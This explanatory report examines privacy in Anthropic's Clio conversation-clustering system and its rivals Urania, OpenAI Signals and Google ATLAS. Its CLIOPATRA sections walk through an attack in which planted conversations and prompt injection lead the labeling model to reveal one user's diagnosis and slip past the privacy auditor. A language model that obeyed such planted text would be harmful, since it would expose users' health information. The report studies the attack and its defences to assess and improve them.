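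The two runs in *CanaryBench* suggest that a minimum cluster size can remove many topics but few conversations. The minimum of 25 removed 22 of the 54 clusters, or 41%, but those clusters held only about 7% of the canaries. If the canaries were spread evenly, the missing clusters contained about 220 of the 3,000 conversations, around ten each. Mehta reports that the coherence score rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.662, but that score measures how similar the conversations in a cluster are, not whether topics are missing. A chart of the most popular uses would look almost the same after such a cut, but an analyst looking for unanticipated uses would lose about two in five topics.

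## What happens when someone plants conversations?

An outsider can defeat a minimum cluster size by supplying nearly all of a cluster's members. The rule counts accounts, so 49 fake accounts plus one real user count the same as 50 real users. *CLIOPATRA*, a March 2026 paper from researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside and Google Research, describes an attack that exploits this weakness. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has since accepted the paper. The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio that ran on Claude models and named the right disease for 39% of their invented patients, compared with 22% by guessing. The attack would be much harder to carry out against Anthropic's own system, which analyzes far more conversations and selects them at random.

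### Alone in a cluster of fifty

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 and an attacker wants to learn about a colleague's health. The attacker opens accounts and holds 49 conversations similar to one the colleague has probably had. If k-means groups the colleague's summary with the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and gets a label. The label should describe what 50 people have in common, but the attacker already knows what is in 49 of the conversations, so anything new in the label must have come from the colleague.

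If the colleague's summary ends up elsewhere, the planted cluster has only 49 members and Clio discards it. A label is therefore evidence that the colleague's summary is in the cluster. Sampling within the cluster doesn't protect the colleague either, because the labeling call reads up to 50 summaries and the cluster has exactly 50 when the colleague's is included.

K-anonymity has the same weakness, since a publisher who counts matching rows doesn't know which rows someone made up. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted calls the method "a new and clever take on an old attack". The new part is prompt injection, which means planting text that changes how a model reading it behaves. Without it, a labeling model would tend to describe the 49 similar conversations and ignore the one that differs. Ted also points out that Tamkin and colleagues didn't consider planted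 conversations when they listed Clio's remaining risks.

### The test on invented patients

The researchers ran their copy of Clio on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, with a minimum cluster size of 50 and an average of 50 conversations per cluster. In each run they added the planted conversations and one of their 100 synthetic medical chats, then tried to work out the patient's disease from the labels. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of the possible diseases. The researchers didn't attack Anthropic's servers or any real user.

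The attacker also knew the minimum cluster size. Anthropic doesn't publish it, but *CLIOPATRA* notes that the smallest base cluster in one of the Clio paper's displays has 51 conversations, so 50 was a reasonable guess for 2024.

Many of the chats were about someone other than the user, such as a relative, a client or a pupil, so the attacker might have learned the disease of someone who had never used the assistant.

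The researchers paired each of the four small summarizing models from their leakage test with a larger model of the same family, which wrote the labels. For Claude, the larger model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the original labeling model was no longer available. The researchers checked the labels with a simple text search for the patient's details and the names of diseases. They also gave all the labels to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it pick the disease. The model caught cases that the search missed, such as labels that mentioned an "elderly man" instead of a 90-year-old, or a kidney infection instead of pyelonephritis.

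If no label helped, the attacker guessed from the age, gender and symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Target grouped with planted conversations | Right disease, simple matching | Right disease, with a model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |

Qwen's targets were the easiest to group and read, probably because its summaries kept the most symptoms and diseases even before any attack. Claude's labels revealed the least, possibly because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude.

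In a separate test where the attacker knew five symptoms, Clio's privacy auditor flagged none of the 205 labels from which the attack extracted a disease.

### How much of the success was guessing?

These success rates include lucky guesses. The researchers also tested an attacker who answers only when a label reveals the disease. That attacker was right every time, which matters because someone who knows an answer is correct can act on it.

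If $a$ is the share of targets for which a label gives the answer, and $b$ is the success rate of guessing on the rest, the overall success rate is

$$s=a+(1-a)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For Qwen with simple matching, this gives $(0.71-0.22)/0.78\approx 0.63$, close to the 65% the researchers measured. For Claude models, it gives about 0.15, so the labels revealed the disease of roughly 15 patients in 100, and guesses account for the rest of the 34%.

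The paper's current abstract gives a 65% success rate, which matches none of the rates in the table. That figure is probably the share of Qwen targets for which the attacker could answer with certainty. An earlier abstract gave 39%, which is the Claude result with a model's help.

The baseline also depends on how well the attacker guesses. When the researchers gave the guessing model a worked example for each disease, its success rate rose from 22% to 36%, and that of the attack on Claude with simple matching rose from 34% to 44%. The attack's advantage for Claude therefore shrank from 12 percentage points to 8, although the researchers write that the advantage stayed constant. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a better guesser already gets some of the answers that the labels would have revealed. By the same formula, the labels still revealed the disease of about 13% of patients.

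### More symptoms, more conversations

The attack works better for someone who already knows more about the patient. In another test, the researchers created new patients with at least five symptoms each and told the attacker five of each patient's symptoms. Guessing was right half the time, while the attack, using simple matching, succeeded for 63% of targets with Claude models and 93% with Qwen. A stranger is unlikely to know five symptoms, but a former partner or a close colleague might.

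Adding more real conversations had the opposite effect. The table shows results for Claude models with five known symptoms. The researchers report the success rates and the share of certain answers, and the other two columns follow from their settings.

| Real conversations | Approximate number of clusters | Planted share of all conversations | Right disease, including guesses | Attacker could answer with certainty |
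|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.7% | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 54% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 52% | 2% |

The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so a hundred times as many conversations meant a hundred times as many clusters, each covering a much narrower range of meaning. The attacker has to predict roughly what the target's summary will look like, and with narrower clusters, a small error is more likely to put the target and the planted conversations in different clusters.

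The 2% figure comes from two successes in 100 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot used about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest test did.

The researchers defend their use of small samples by pointing out that Tamkin and colleagues used only 5,000 conversations in their privacy test. The comparison is not quite fair. A privacy test of ordinary labels can use a sample because it only has to show how often labels leak private information. But the number of surrounding conversations changes how well the attack works, so a result at 1,000 conversations doesn't show how well it would work at a million.

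Their better argument is that a privacy system should protect the worst-off user, not only the average one. If two people in a hundred are exposed, protecting the other 98 doesn't help them. This is a sound standard for a system that claims to be safe by design, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is to succeed in practice, which is what Anthropic disputes.

### Anthropic's reply

The researchers told Clio's creators about the attack. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the creators replied promptly, commented on whether such an attacker was realistic, and acknowledged the overall risk from this kind of attack. They were considering better detection and filtering of sensitive content in summaries and labels, and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

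The researchers don't think these changes will be enough. They argue that removing personal details from text can only be so reliable, and that an attacker can make the planted conversations harder to detect. In their view, only a formal guarantee would close the gap. (One of the three, Peter Kairouz of Google Research, also helped to write the paper on Urania, a rival system with such a guarantee, which held up better against the same attack.)

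Anthropic wrote in August 2026, in the threat model for data it shares with outside researchers, that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know what question a study asked, or when to plant conversations for it, since Anthropic publishes the sampling period only afterward. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a cluster large enough to keep, and get past automated and human review.

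Most of these obstacles are real, but the automated review is a weak obstacle if it depends on an auditor like the one in the experiment. Anthropic also understates what an attacker gains by describing it as moving "a handful of abstracted cluster labels". Someone who wants one person's diagnosis needs only one label, and that disclosure is one of the harms in the threat model.

### Would it work on a live system?

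Random sampling is probably the biggest obstacle. An attacker can plant more conversations to make up for those the sample misses, but can't make the sample more likely to include the target's conversation. If a study samples one fortieth of Claude's traffic, the target's conversation has a 2.5% chance of being included. If the attack is certain to succeed for 2% of sampled targets, the combined chance is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, even for an attacker who knows five symptoms. Each new study gives the attacker another chance, but only if the target has a relevant conversation during that study's sampling period.

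Because of the same sampling, the attacker would need to plant nearly 2,000 conversations to get about 49 into the study. With a minimum of 1,000, the number would be about 40,000. The higher minimums that Anthropic plans would raise the number proportionally without removing the weakness. The attacker would also need many accounts. *CLIOPATRA* cites the coordinated accounts that Clio found as evidence that people can create accounts in bulk. However, Anthropic found and removed those accounts, and it uses Clio to look for patterns like thousands of near-identical conversations from many accounts.

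The attack's success also depends on what the summaries describe. The researchers attacked summaries of each user's request, which are likely to mention a medical problem. If the summaries described how frustrated users were, guessing the target's symptoms wouldn't help an attacker place the planted conversations in the target's cluster.

The attacker would also be less certain of the answer. In the experiment, each run put one invented patient among WildChat conversations, few of which would have described anyone similar. A sample of 250,000 Claude conversations might include several men of the same age with the same symptom, and the attacker could learn the wrong man's disease. The tests with more conversations don't show whether this would happen, because the researchers generated only the planted cluster's label, to save money, and gave it to the attacker. In a full run of 100,000 conversations,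 the attacker would have to find the right label among roughly 2,000.

Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. If 49 planted conversations could reach the publication threshold by being merged with another small cluster, a published label would no longer show that the target was in the cluster.

An attacker would also have to adapt the planted text to unknown models. The researchers could test their text on the same models that their copy of Clio used, and they adjusted it for each model family. Anthropic's current models aren't public, and its labeling prompt may contain a privacy instruction that the researchers' copy lacked. Newer models might resist planted text better, but nobody has published a test of this on Anthropic's current setup.

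Seeing Clio's results has become less of an obstacle for an attacker since March. When the researchers wrote the paper, it was possible that only Anthropic's employees could read Clio's labels, in which case an outsider would have needed a curious employee's help. Ted mentioned limited access and sampling as reasons Clio might be safe enough in practice without a formal guarantee. But Anthropic has since published the clusters from its three pilot studies and hopes to expand the program. This doesn't necessarily contradict its plan to restrict access to Clio, since outside researchers receive the results without running the system themselves, but the results are all an attacker needs.

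Anthropic's staff read every cluster name and description before publishing those clusters. A label about one middle-aged man with a history of lung cancer would stand out among labels about large groups, so human review could stop the basic attack. The researchers also built a version of the attack that mostly kept the patient's age and gender out of the label. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 64% of targets, about the same as the basic attack. Age or gender still appeared in 18% of the labels for correctly grouped targets. A reviewer would find labels without those details harder to spot. The Imperial College specialists worked only from finished clusters, so their audit didn't test planted conversations.

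The results apply more directly to small organisations that run their own copy of Clio. *CLIOPATRA* calls such systems "inherently unsafe" when they analyze only 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. That wording is strong, since with Claude models the attacker could give an answer for only 8% of targets at 10,000 conversations. But a company with a few hundred employees might analyze every conversation instead of a sample, and its staff may know each other's ages and health complaints and be able to read the labels. If the company sets no minimum cluster size, as in the Kura example with a cluster of three, an attacker may not need to plant conversations at all.

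## Can the step be redesigned so that one user cannot change the label?

Yes, but the labels lose much of their detail. Urania, a system from Google Research, mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect a label, and its labeling model never reads users' summaries. In tests, Urania at its strictest setting missed more than nine in ten of the topics that a Clio-like system found. OpenAI avoids free-text labels by counting conversations in categories it chose in advance. In studies of their own assistants, Google and Microsoft still have a model read many users' summaries in a single call.

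### What differential privacy promises

Urania's limit comes from differential privacy, a guarantee about any program that turns a dataset into a published result. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of each possible result by only a set amount. If $x$ and $x'$ are datasets that differ by one record, $M$ is the program and $E$ is any set of results, then

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

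The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the multiplier, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some published label mentions hepatitis without Maria's conversation in the data. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, adding her conversation could raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. An outsider who was 50% sure that her conversation was in the data could become at most about 73% sure after seeing the labels. With $\varepsilon=5$, the multiplier is about 148, so the mention of hepatitis could become certain, and the outsider could become about 99% sure.

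The number $\delta$ (delta) is an allowance for rare failures. A program that published each conversation in full with probability 0.00001 would still satisfy the definition above, but it would expose about ten people in a dataset of a million. A safe $\delta$ is therefore much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the other records contain, even if an attacker wrote all of them. It is therefore well suited to defending against the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, where the target's conversation determines whether a label appears. With a small $\varepsilon$, that conversation could change the label's probability only slightly.

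Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that many records share. If 80 students at a small college ask about the same exam, removing one student leaves 79, and the label can still describe the exam. A label can also describe a brewery's closing if enough of its workers ask for help.

### How Urania writes a label

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general order of Clio's stages but adds noise wherever information from users' conversations passes into the result.

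1. A model summarizes each conversation in at most 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. It outputs only the centres, because a list of which conversations belong to which cluster would reveal that each one was in the data. The program then privately assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
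3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model reads one summary at a time and picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the picks for each keyword, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.
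5. The labeling model receives only those keywords, and writes a name and a two-sentence description.

Suppose the brewery workers' summaries fall into a cluster about job applications. The model might pick "cover letter", "interview" and "manufacturing" for that cluster. It can't pick "brewery" unless that word is on the list, and it can't reveal the spring closure or the outside buyer.

One conversation can add 1 to as many as five counts, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. For each keyword, the program draws a whole number $z$ with probability

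$$\Pr[z]\propto e^{-\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}|z|/5}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}$ is the share of $\varepsilon$ set aside for the keyword counts. At $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}=4$, the noise typically shifts a count by one or two. With 200 keywords, though, the largest of the 200 draws will be around 6, so a keyword that fits nobody could beat one that fits five people. At $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}=1$, the largest draw will be around 23. The size threshold has a similar side effect. An empty cluster can pass it by chance, in which case the program picks keywords at random and the label describes no conversations.

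The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the values for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. The number of clusters doesn't affect the total, because each conversation belongs to only one. The labeling step adds nothing to the total, because the model receives only the keywords. Further processing can't weaken the guarantee on them, however strong the model is. Planted instructions can reach the model only as words from the list.

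For the same reason, Urania doesn't depend on scrubbing. Its summary prompt has no instruction to omit personal details, and one summary in the paper gives the full name of a chemical company. The label for that conversation's cluster, "Chemical Company Profile: Manufacturing, Performance, and Optimization", doesn't include the name.

The keyword list also has to be safe, because a rare word on it could reveal that somebody used it. In two of the four methods that Liu and colleagues tried, software or a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. The program again adds noise to the counts and keeps only the keywords that enough conversations share. If this step had $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, a word would need to appear in about 55 conversations to have an even chance of being kept. A model then cuts the list to about 200 words. A third method takes the list from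 public chats, so making the list uses no private data.

The fourth method starts from the public list and has a model read several private conversations together to suggest missing words. A single call therefore once again reads several users' text, although the program still filters the suggestions before using them.

### How well does it protect people in tests?

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their own simplified copy of Clio. They generated 99 ordinary conversations and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They measured how closely any resulting label matched the sensitive conversation. They report AUC, the chance that a run with the sensitive conversation shows a closer match than a run without it. An AUC of 0.5 means that the labels reveal nothing.

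Urania scored 0.53 and Simple-Clio scored 0.58. This difference could easily be chance, though the researchers call it clear. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the gap between them. Simple-Clio also lacks Clio's main safeguards, since its published version has no privacy instruction, minimum cluster size or auditor. The test was easy for both systems because nobody was trying to extract anything.

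*CLIOPATRA* provides a harder test by attacking a version of Urania at $\varepsilon=25$ and $\varepsilon=50$, with the list of possible diseases as the keyword list. This favours the attacker, because every keyword that reaches a label is the name of a disease. The table shows how often the attacker was right when a label seemed to contain the answer.

| Models running the system | Urania, $\varepsilon=25$ | Urania, $\varepsilon=50$ | Clio |
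|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Noise makes the attacker less certain, because a disease in a label may be there by accident. If the attacker knew five symptoms, as in the paper's test of the auditor, guessing without any labels would be right about half the time, so the answers at $\varepsilon=25$ would be no better than guesses. The paper doesn't report how many patients the attacker got an answer for, so these figures can't be compared with the success rates against Clio.

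Both values of $\varepsilon$ are far too high for the guarantee to offer much protection. At $\varepsilon=25$ the multiplier is about 72 billion, so the guarantee allows one person's conversation to raise the chance of a result from one in 72 billion to certainty. *CLIOPATRA* acknowledges that real deployments typically use lower values. The protection in the table therefore comes from the noise and the keyword list in this particular test, and a cleverer attack might succeed more often without violating the guarantee. Liu and colleagues ran their own privacy test at $\varepsilon=21$, which is also too high.

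### One conversation or one user?

Urania protects single conversations, but most people have more than one. If someone has $m$ conversations in the data, the epsilon for all of them together is $m\varepsilon$. For the landlord with 120 conversations about the same tenant, even $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is very strict for one conversation, would give a total epsilon of 12 and a multiplier of about 160,000.

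That is a serious gap for a system meant to protect people. The landlord's conversations would probably land in one cluster and could determine its top keywords. The simplest remedy is to keep only one conversation per account, which would discard a lot of data from heavy users. The researchers leave user-level protection as an open problem, and the *CLIOPATRA* test assumed one conversation per user.

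### What the labels lose

Liu and colleagues measured usefulness on a public dataset of chats collected by LMSYS, a research group that runs a chatbot comparison site. They treated Simple-Clio's labels as correct and calculated the share of its topics that also appeared in Urania's. Each epsilon value below includes 1 for building the keyword list.

| Setting, in the researchers' terms | Total $\varepsilon$ | Multiplier | Clusters | Topics found |
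|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | No limit | Not given | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | About 3,700 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | About 3,300 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | Not given | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | About 300 | 8% |

Writing labels from keywords without added noise still found 91% of the topics. Nearly all of the loss came from the noise. The researchers mainly attribute this to the private clustering, which places many cluster centres far from any conversations. They also suspect that it drops certain kinds of conversation. Going from "very low" to "low" privacy removed 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topics that had been found, though they couldn't tell from their test which kinds of conversation disappeared.

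At the "low privacy" setting, a better keyword list, which a model drew up from the conversations, raised the share of topics from 46% to 59%.

The surviving labels are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio's label was "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which is too vague to be useful. "Russian" may not have been on the list.

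A model acting as a judge nevertheless preferred Urania's labels in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because when the judge scored the labels separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 as summaries of individual conversations. The researchers suspect that the judge mistook breadth for completeness and that people would notice the missing detail, but they did not have people rate the labels.

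They also measured how close each of Urania's labels was in meaning to the nearest Simple-Clio label. The strictest setting scored highest, but the score doesn't reflect the topics that disappeared, because it covers only the labels that Urania produced.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

A developer can avoid these problems by using preset categories instead of writing labels. According to *CLIOPATRA*, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use first removed personal details from conversations with an automatic filter, then ran five classifiers on them. Each classifier chose from a preset list of up to 333 categories, and OpenAI published only totals over at least 100 users. A classifier needs to read only one conversation at a time, so no call has to contain several users' text. Because the categories are preset, a user can add to a total but can't put any words into the results.

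OpenAI has since turned this kind of study into a regular series called Signals. OpenAI (2026) lists automatic classification, minimum group sizes and differential privacy among the safeguards. The series also excludes users who declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training.

Noise distorts these totals much less than it distorts Urania's labels. The categories already exist, so OpenAI doesn't need private clustering or a private keyword list. If each user contributed one message and $\varepsilon$ were 1, the noise would typically change a total by one or two messages, which is negligible in a category of 100,000.

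That description gives neither $\varepsilon$ nor the minimum group size, so we can't use it to judge how strong OpenAI's guarantee is. For the method, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to a data dictionary included in the download.

Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. OpenAI planned quarterly updates, and its February 2026 charts start in July 2024. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026, so many of the same messages have probably counted towards more than one release. If OpenAI draws new noise each time, the epsilons add up. Reusing the old noisy figures for past months would avoid this.

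Planted conversations could still reveal information about real users in a system with fixed categories and no noise. Suppose a category appears in the results only if it has at least 100 users. If an attacker put 99 fake users into a rare category, its appearance would reveal that at least one real user belonged there. *CLIOPATRA* raises this possibility but doesn't test it. Adding noise to both the totals and the threshold would make the result ambiguous.

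### Google and Microsoft still pool summaries

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) uses both clusters and fixed categories. It analyzed about 14.7 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search from two weeks in April 2026. After filters removed personal details, a model summarized each interaction, and software grouped the summaries into 550,407 clusters. A small Gemini model then labeled each cluster from a sample of its summaries and contrasting summaries from nearby clusters, much as Clio's model does.

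Google then has a model assign each labeled cluster to a category in an official US classification of jobs and work tasks, or of how people spend their time outside work. The software forces the model to choose from the list. Most of the published findings are totals for these categories, so a personal detail in a cluster label would normally be seen only by the small team with access to the data.

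Google's clusters average about 27 interactions each, and Google discards only those with fewer than 10 users. If its labeling call read up to 50 summaries, as Clio's does, it would read every summary in an average cluster. Google has reduced what the public can learn from a label, but a model still reads closely related summaries from small groups of people.

Google also applies the minimum of 10 users to every combination it analyzes, such as an occupation within a country. Its filters are meant to remove health information, but the study reports that nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government questions came outside office hours. The filters must therefore leave enough detail for a model to recognize a medical topic.

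The fixed categories are often wrong at the finest level. Iscenko and colleagues tested the pipeline on 18,801 artificial requests with known categories.

| Classification | Number of categories | Clusters in the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Major occupation groups | 23 | 72% |
| Occupations | 1,016 | 42% |
| Work tasks | 18,797 | 23% |
| Major activities outside work | 17 | 73% |
| Detailed activities outside work | 456 | 24% |

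Some of these errors come from the classifications themselves. Building a nest box with your own child and building one with a nephew fall under different major activities, but people asking for instructions rarely mention which child it is. People also disagree about such categories. In one older survey that the researchers cite, workers and their employers disagreed 17% of the time about which of 11 broad occupation groups the worker belonged to.

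Microsoft's 2026 study of health questions to its Copilot assistant is closer to Clio. *CLIOPATRA* describes a pipeline that automatically scrubs the conversations, summarizes them without repeating users' own words, and has a model group the summaries and name the groups. It cites the batch method of Wan and colleagues for this last step, which gives the model many summaries in each call. Every conversation in the study is about health, so each call would combine medical summaries from many people.

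| System | Does one call read several users' text? | What the published results contain |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | Yes | Free-text labels |
| Urania | No, except in one way of building the keyword list | Free-text labels written from shared keywords |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT study | The design doesn't require it | Totals for preset categories |
| Google's ATLAS | Yes | Mostly totals for official categories |
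| Microsoft's Copilot health study | Yes | Topics that a model found and named |

### Keeping staff out as well

Urania's guarantee covers only the published labels. The company that runs it still holds the conversations and summaries, and an employee or intruder might read them. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a newer design that addresses this. A model analyzes the data inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the operator out. The system combines the model's outputs with differential privacy before anything leaves that environment.

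Google uses this design to study how people use Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones, and has published the software so that outsiders can check its claims. The sealed hardware keeps people from reading the raw data, but it wouldn't stop a label from repeating one user's illness. Differential privacy reduces that risk by adding noise, which limits what a result can reveal about one record, but it doesn't protect the data before that result exists.

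### What happens to unexpected uses?

Fixed categories make it hard to discover unexpected uses. OpenAI's February report sorts messages into seven broad topics, such as "Writing" and "Technical help", with "Other" for the rest. It would probably have counted the search-engine spam that Clio helped to find as writing, and the spam would have gone unnoticed. ATLAS assigns every cluster to an existing category, so a new kind of work, or a job that doesn't exist in the United States, ends up under the nearest American equivalent. The ATLAS paper acknowledges this risk for other countries and lists new AI-enabled work as one of the things to detect better.

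This hardly matters for measuring known uses, where totals with added noise are the better choice because they protect people more reliably than free-text labels. But a developer relying on them to find new kinds of abuse would miss much of it.

Urania falls in between. Differential privacy doesn't by itself hide a new use that thousands of people share, because no single conversation changes the overall pattern much. The list of 200 keywords is a larger obstacle to detecting a new use. If there are too many keywords, the model is prompted to keep the most common and representative ones, so a word for something new is likely to be dropped first.

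A longer keyword list might recover some of this detail. With 2,000 keywords instead of 200 and $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}=4$, the largest accidental count would rise only from about 6 to about 9, which matters little if the program samples hundreds of conversations from a cluster. The labels could then be more specific, though each word taken from private conversations would still have to appear in dozens of them first. The private clustering would also have to improve, because a longer list doesn't help with a topic that has no cluster.

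## When are the limits lifted, and who sees the results?

Anthropic lifts two of Clio's limits when it looks for abuse. It sets no minimum cluster size and doesn't use the privacy auditor. Only a small number of authorized employees may see the results, which staff can trace back to individual accounts. When Anthropic shares results with outside researchers or the public, it keeps both limits and also has people review the labels.

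| Who sees the results | What they see | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized safety staff | Clusters of any size, the accounts behind them and, where needed, conversations | Rules on access |
| Other Anthropic analysts | Cluster labels and statistics | Minimum sizes and the auditor |
| Outside research partners | Labels and totals from their own study | The same, plus legal review and staff who read every label |
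| The public | What the partners received | The same as for partners |

### Safety runs

Tamkin and colleagues drop the two limits to identify and act against accounts that break Anthropic's rules. Either limit could hide the evidence. A minimum of 50 accounts would discard a ring of 12 accounts that write fake invoices. The auditor would give its lowest score to a cluster about harassing a named schoolteacher, and Clio would then remove it. Even if a label passed both checks, staff would learn from it only that somebody was breaking the rules. They had to find the accounts behind the search-engine spam to stop it.

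Safety runs have no minimum cluster size, so the model can label a cluster of three people after reading all of their summaries. No auditor checks the label before staff read it. Tamkin and colleagues mention these two missing limits as examples of how safety runs differ, so there may be other differences. They don't say whether the summarizing model still leaves out names.

On its help page for users, Anthropic calls this "a different version of Clio". It also promises there that, in research and general product analysis, employees get no access to raw conversations and Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behaviour. Those promises don't cover safety runs.

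A safety run can focus on one subject. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. To look for harms that nobody had predicted, it then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated one. Before that year's US elections, Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. For others, Anthropic ran Clio again, read some of the conversations and, in some cases, removed accounts. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

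### Who can open a conversation?

The "traces" feature in Clio's interface opens example conversations from a cluster. Anthropic enables it for public or artificial data, where there is little to protect. On real data, only employees with an authorized business need, such as members of the Trust and Safety team, can use it.

Clio processes the conversations in a secure environment that few employees can enter, and only the clusters leave it. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated Trust and Safety staff read the relevant conversations inside that environment. Users' privacy then depends on those employees and on the security of Anthropic's computers. Anthropic's published threat model and the Imperial College audit do not cover either of these.

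Staff also read conversations to check Clio's accuracy. In the test of 200 summaries, reviewers compared each summary with the full conversation but did not see the conversation's metadata. Anthropic allows a small number of employees to read conversations for limited purposes, including checks on its safety systems.

The customers included also depend on the purpose. The research results in the Clio paper cover only people on the Free and Pro plans, not business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic adds some traffic from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It excludes certain accounts from both kinds of run, including those of trusted organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements.

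### Why a cluster alone doesn't get anyone banned

Anthropic prohibits automatic enforcement based only on Clio's clusters. Tamkin and colleagues explain in the post that introduced Clio that a cluster titled "incite hateful behavior" can lead staff to particular accounts, but a person has to review each account before Anthropic acts.

Clustering makes too many mistakes for anything stricter. At the 3% error rate that Anthropic's reviewers found, banning every account in a cluster of 500 people with one conversation each would include about 15 people whom k-means had put in the wrong group. Others could lose access because the label exaggerated what most of the cluster had done.

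Anthropic's ordinary safety classifiers also make mistakes, and Clio has helped find them. Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two methods mostly agreed. But the classifiers had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed combat statistics and people who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal information. They had also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of those in a cluster labeled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

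This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. In a separate check on 200 conversations, they correlated well with the reviewers' ratings (0.84), but individual ratings can still be wrong. The ratings are safer to use for comparing cluster averages, where many individual errors cancel out, than for deciding whether to ban someone.

In the paper, Anthropic rules out automatic action based "solely" on clusters, which would allow a system to act on a cluster combined with other signals. Both 2024 documents describe practice at the time, and neither contains a commitment about the future.

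### Inside the company

Most analysts at Anthropic see Clio's results as a map or a tree of labels and can't open the conversations themselves. They can colour the map by language, by how fast each cluster is growing or by how often Claude refused, and follow a cluster over time.

Research can inform enforcement. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who browses the writing clusters, notices one called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" and flags it for review. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) says in its post on the pilot with outside researchers that it passes aggregated data to its Safeguards team when a research run reveals violations of its rules. That data contains no accounts, but the team would know what to look for, and a safety run on the same topic could find the people involved.

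Anthropic also interviews volunteers about their experience with AI and tells them it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their own Claude use. Anthropic already knows these people by name, and a minimum number of accounts can't conceal someone's identity in a summary of only that person's conversations. The volunteers' privacy therefore depends on scrubbing and on Anthropic's rules about access.

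### Letting outside researchers in

In August 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and published the results of a pilot with three outside groups. The Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude, and a laboratory at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while they use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves its users. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

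Anthropic, not the researchers, ran the system on Claude data. According to Anthropic's appendix, each group proposed research questions and worded the questions Claude would answer about each conversation. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, and the groups tested it on WildChat. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version before Anthropic ran it on conversations from April and May 2026.

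All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. For METR's study, Anthropic sampled only Claude Code users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The appendix lists no such condition for the other two studies.

Anthropic limited itself to four grounds for objecting to a write-up: user privacy, its own confidential information, advice that would help people break its rules, and inaccurate descriptions of the research. It could not object to a finding for being embarrassing. But it decided which data to share, and it removed or edited some of the labels.

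| Study | Share of clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

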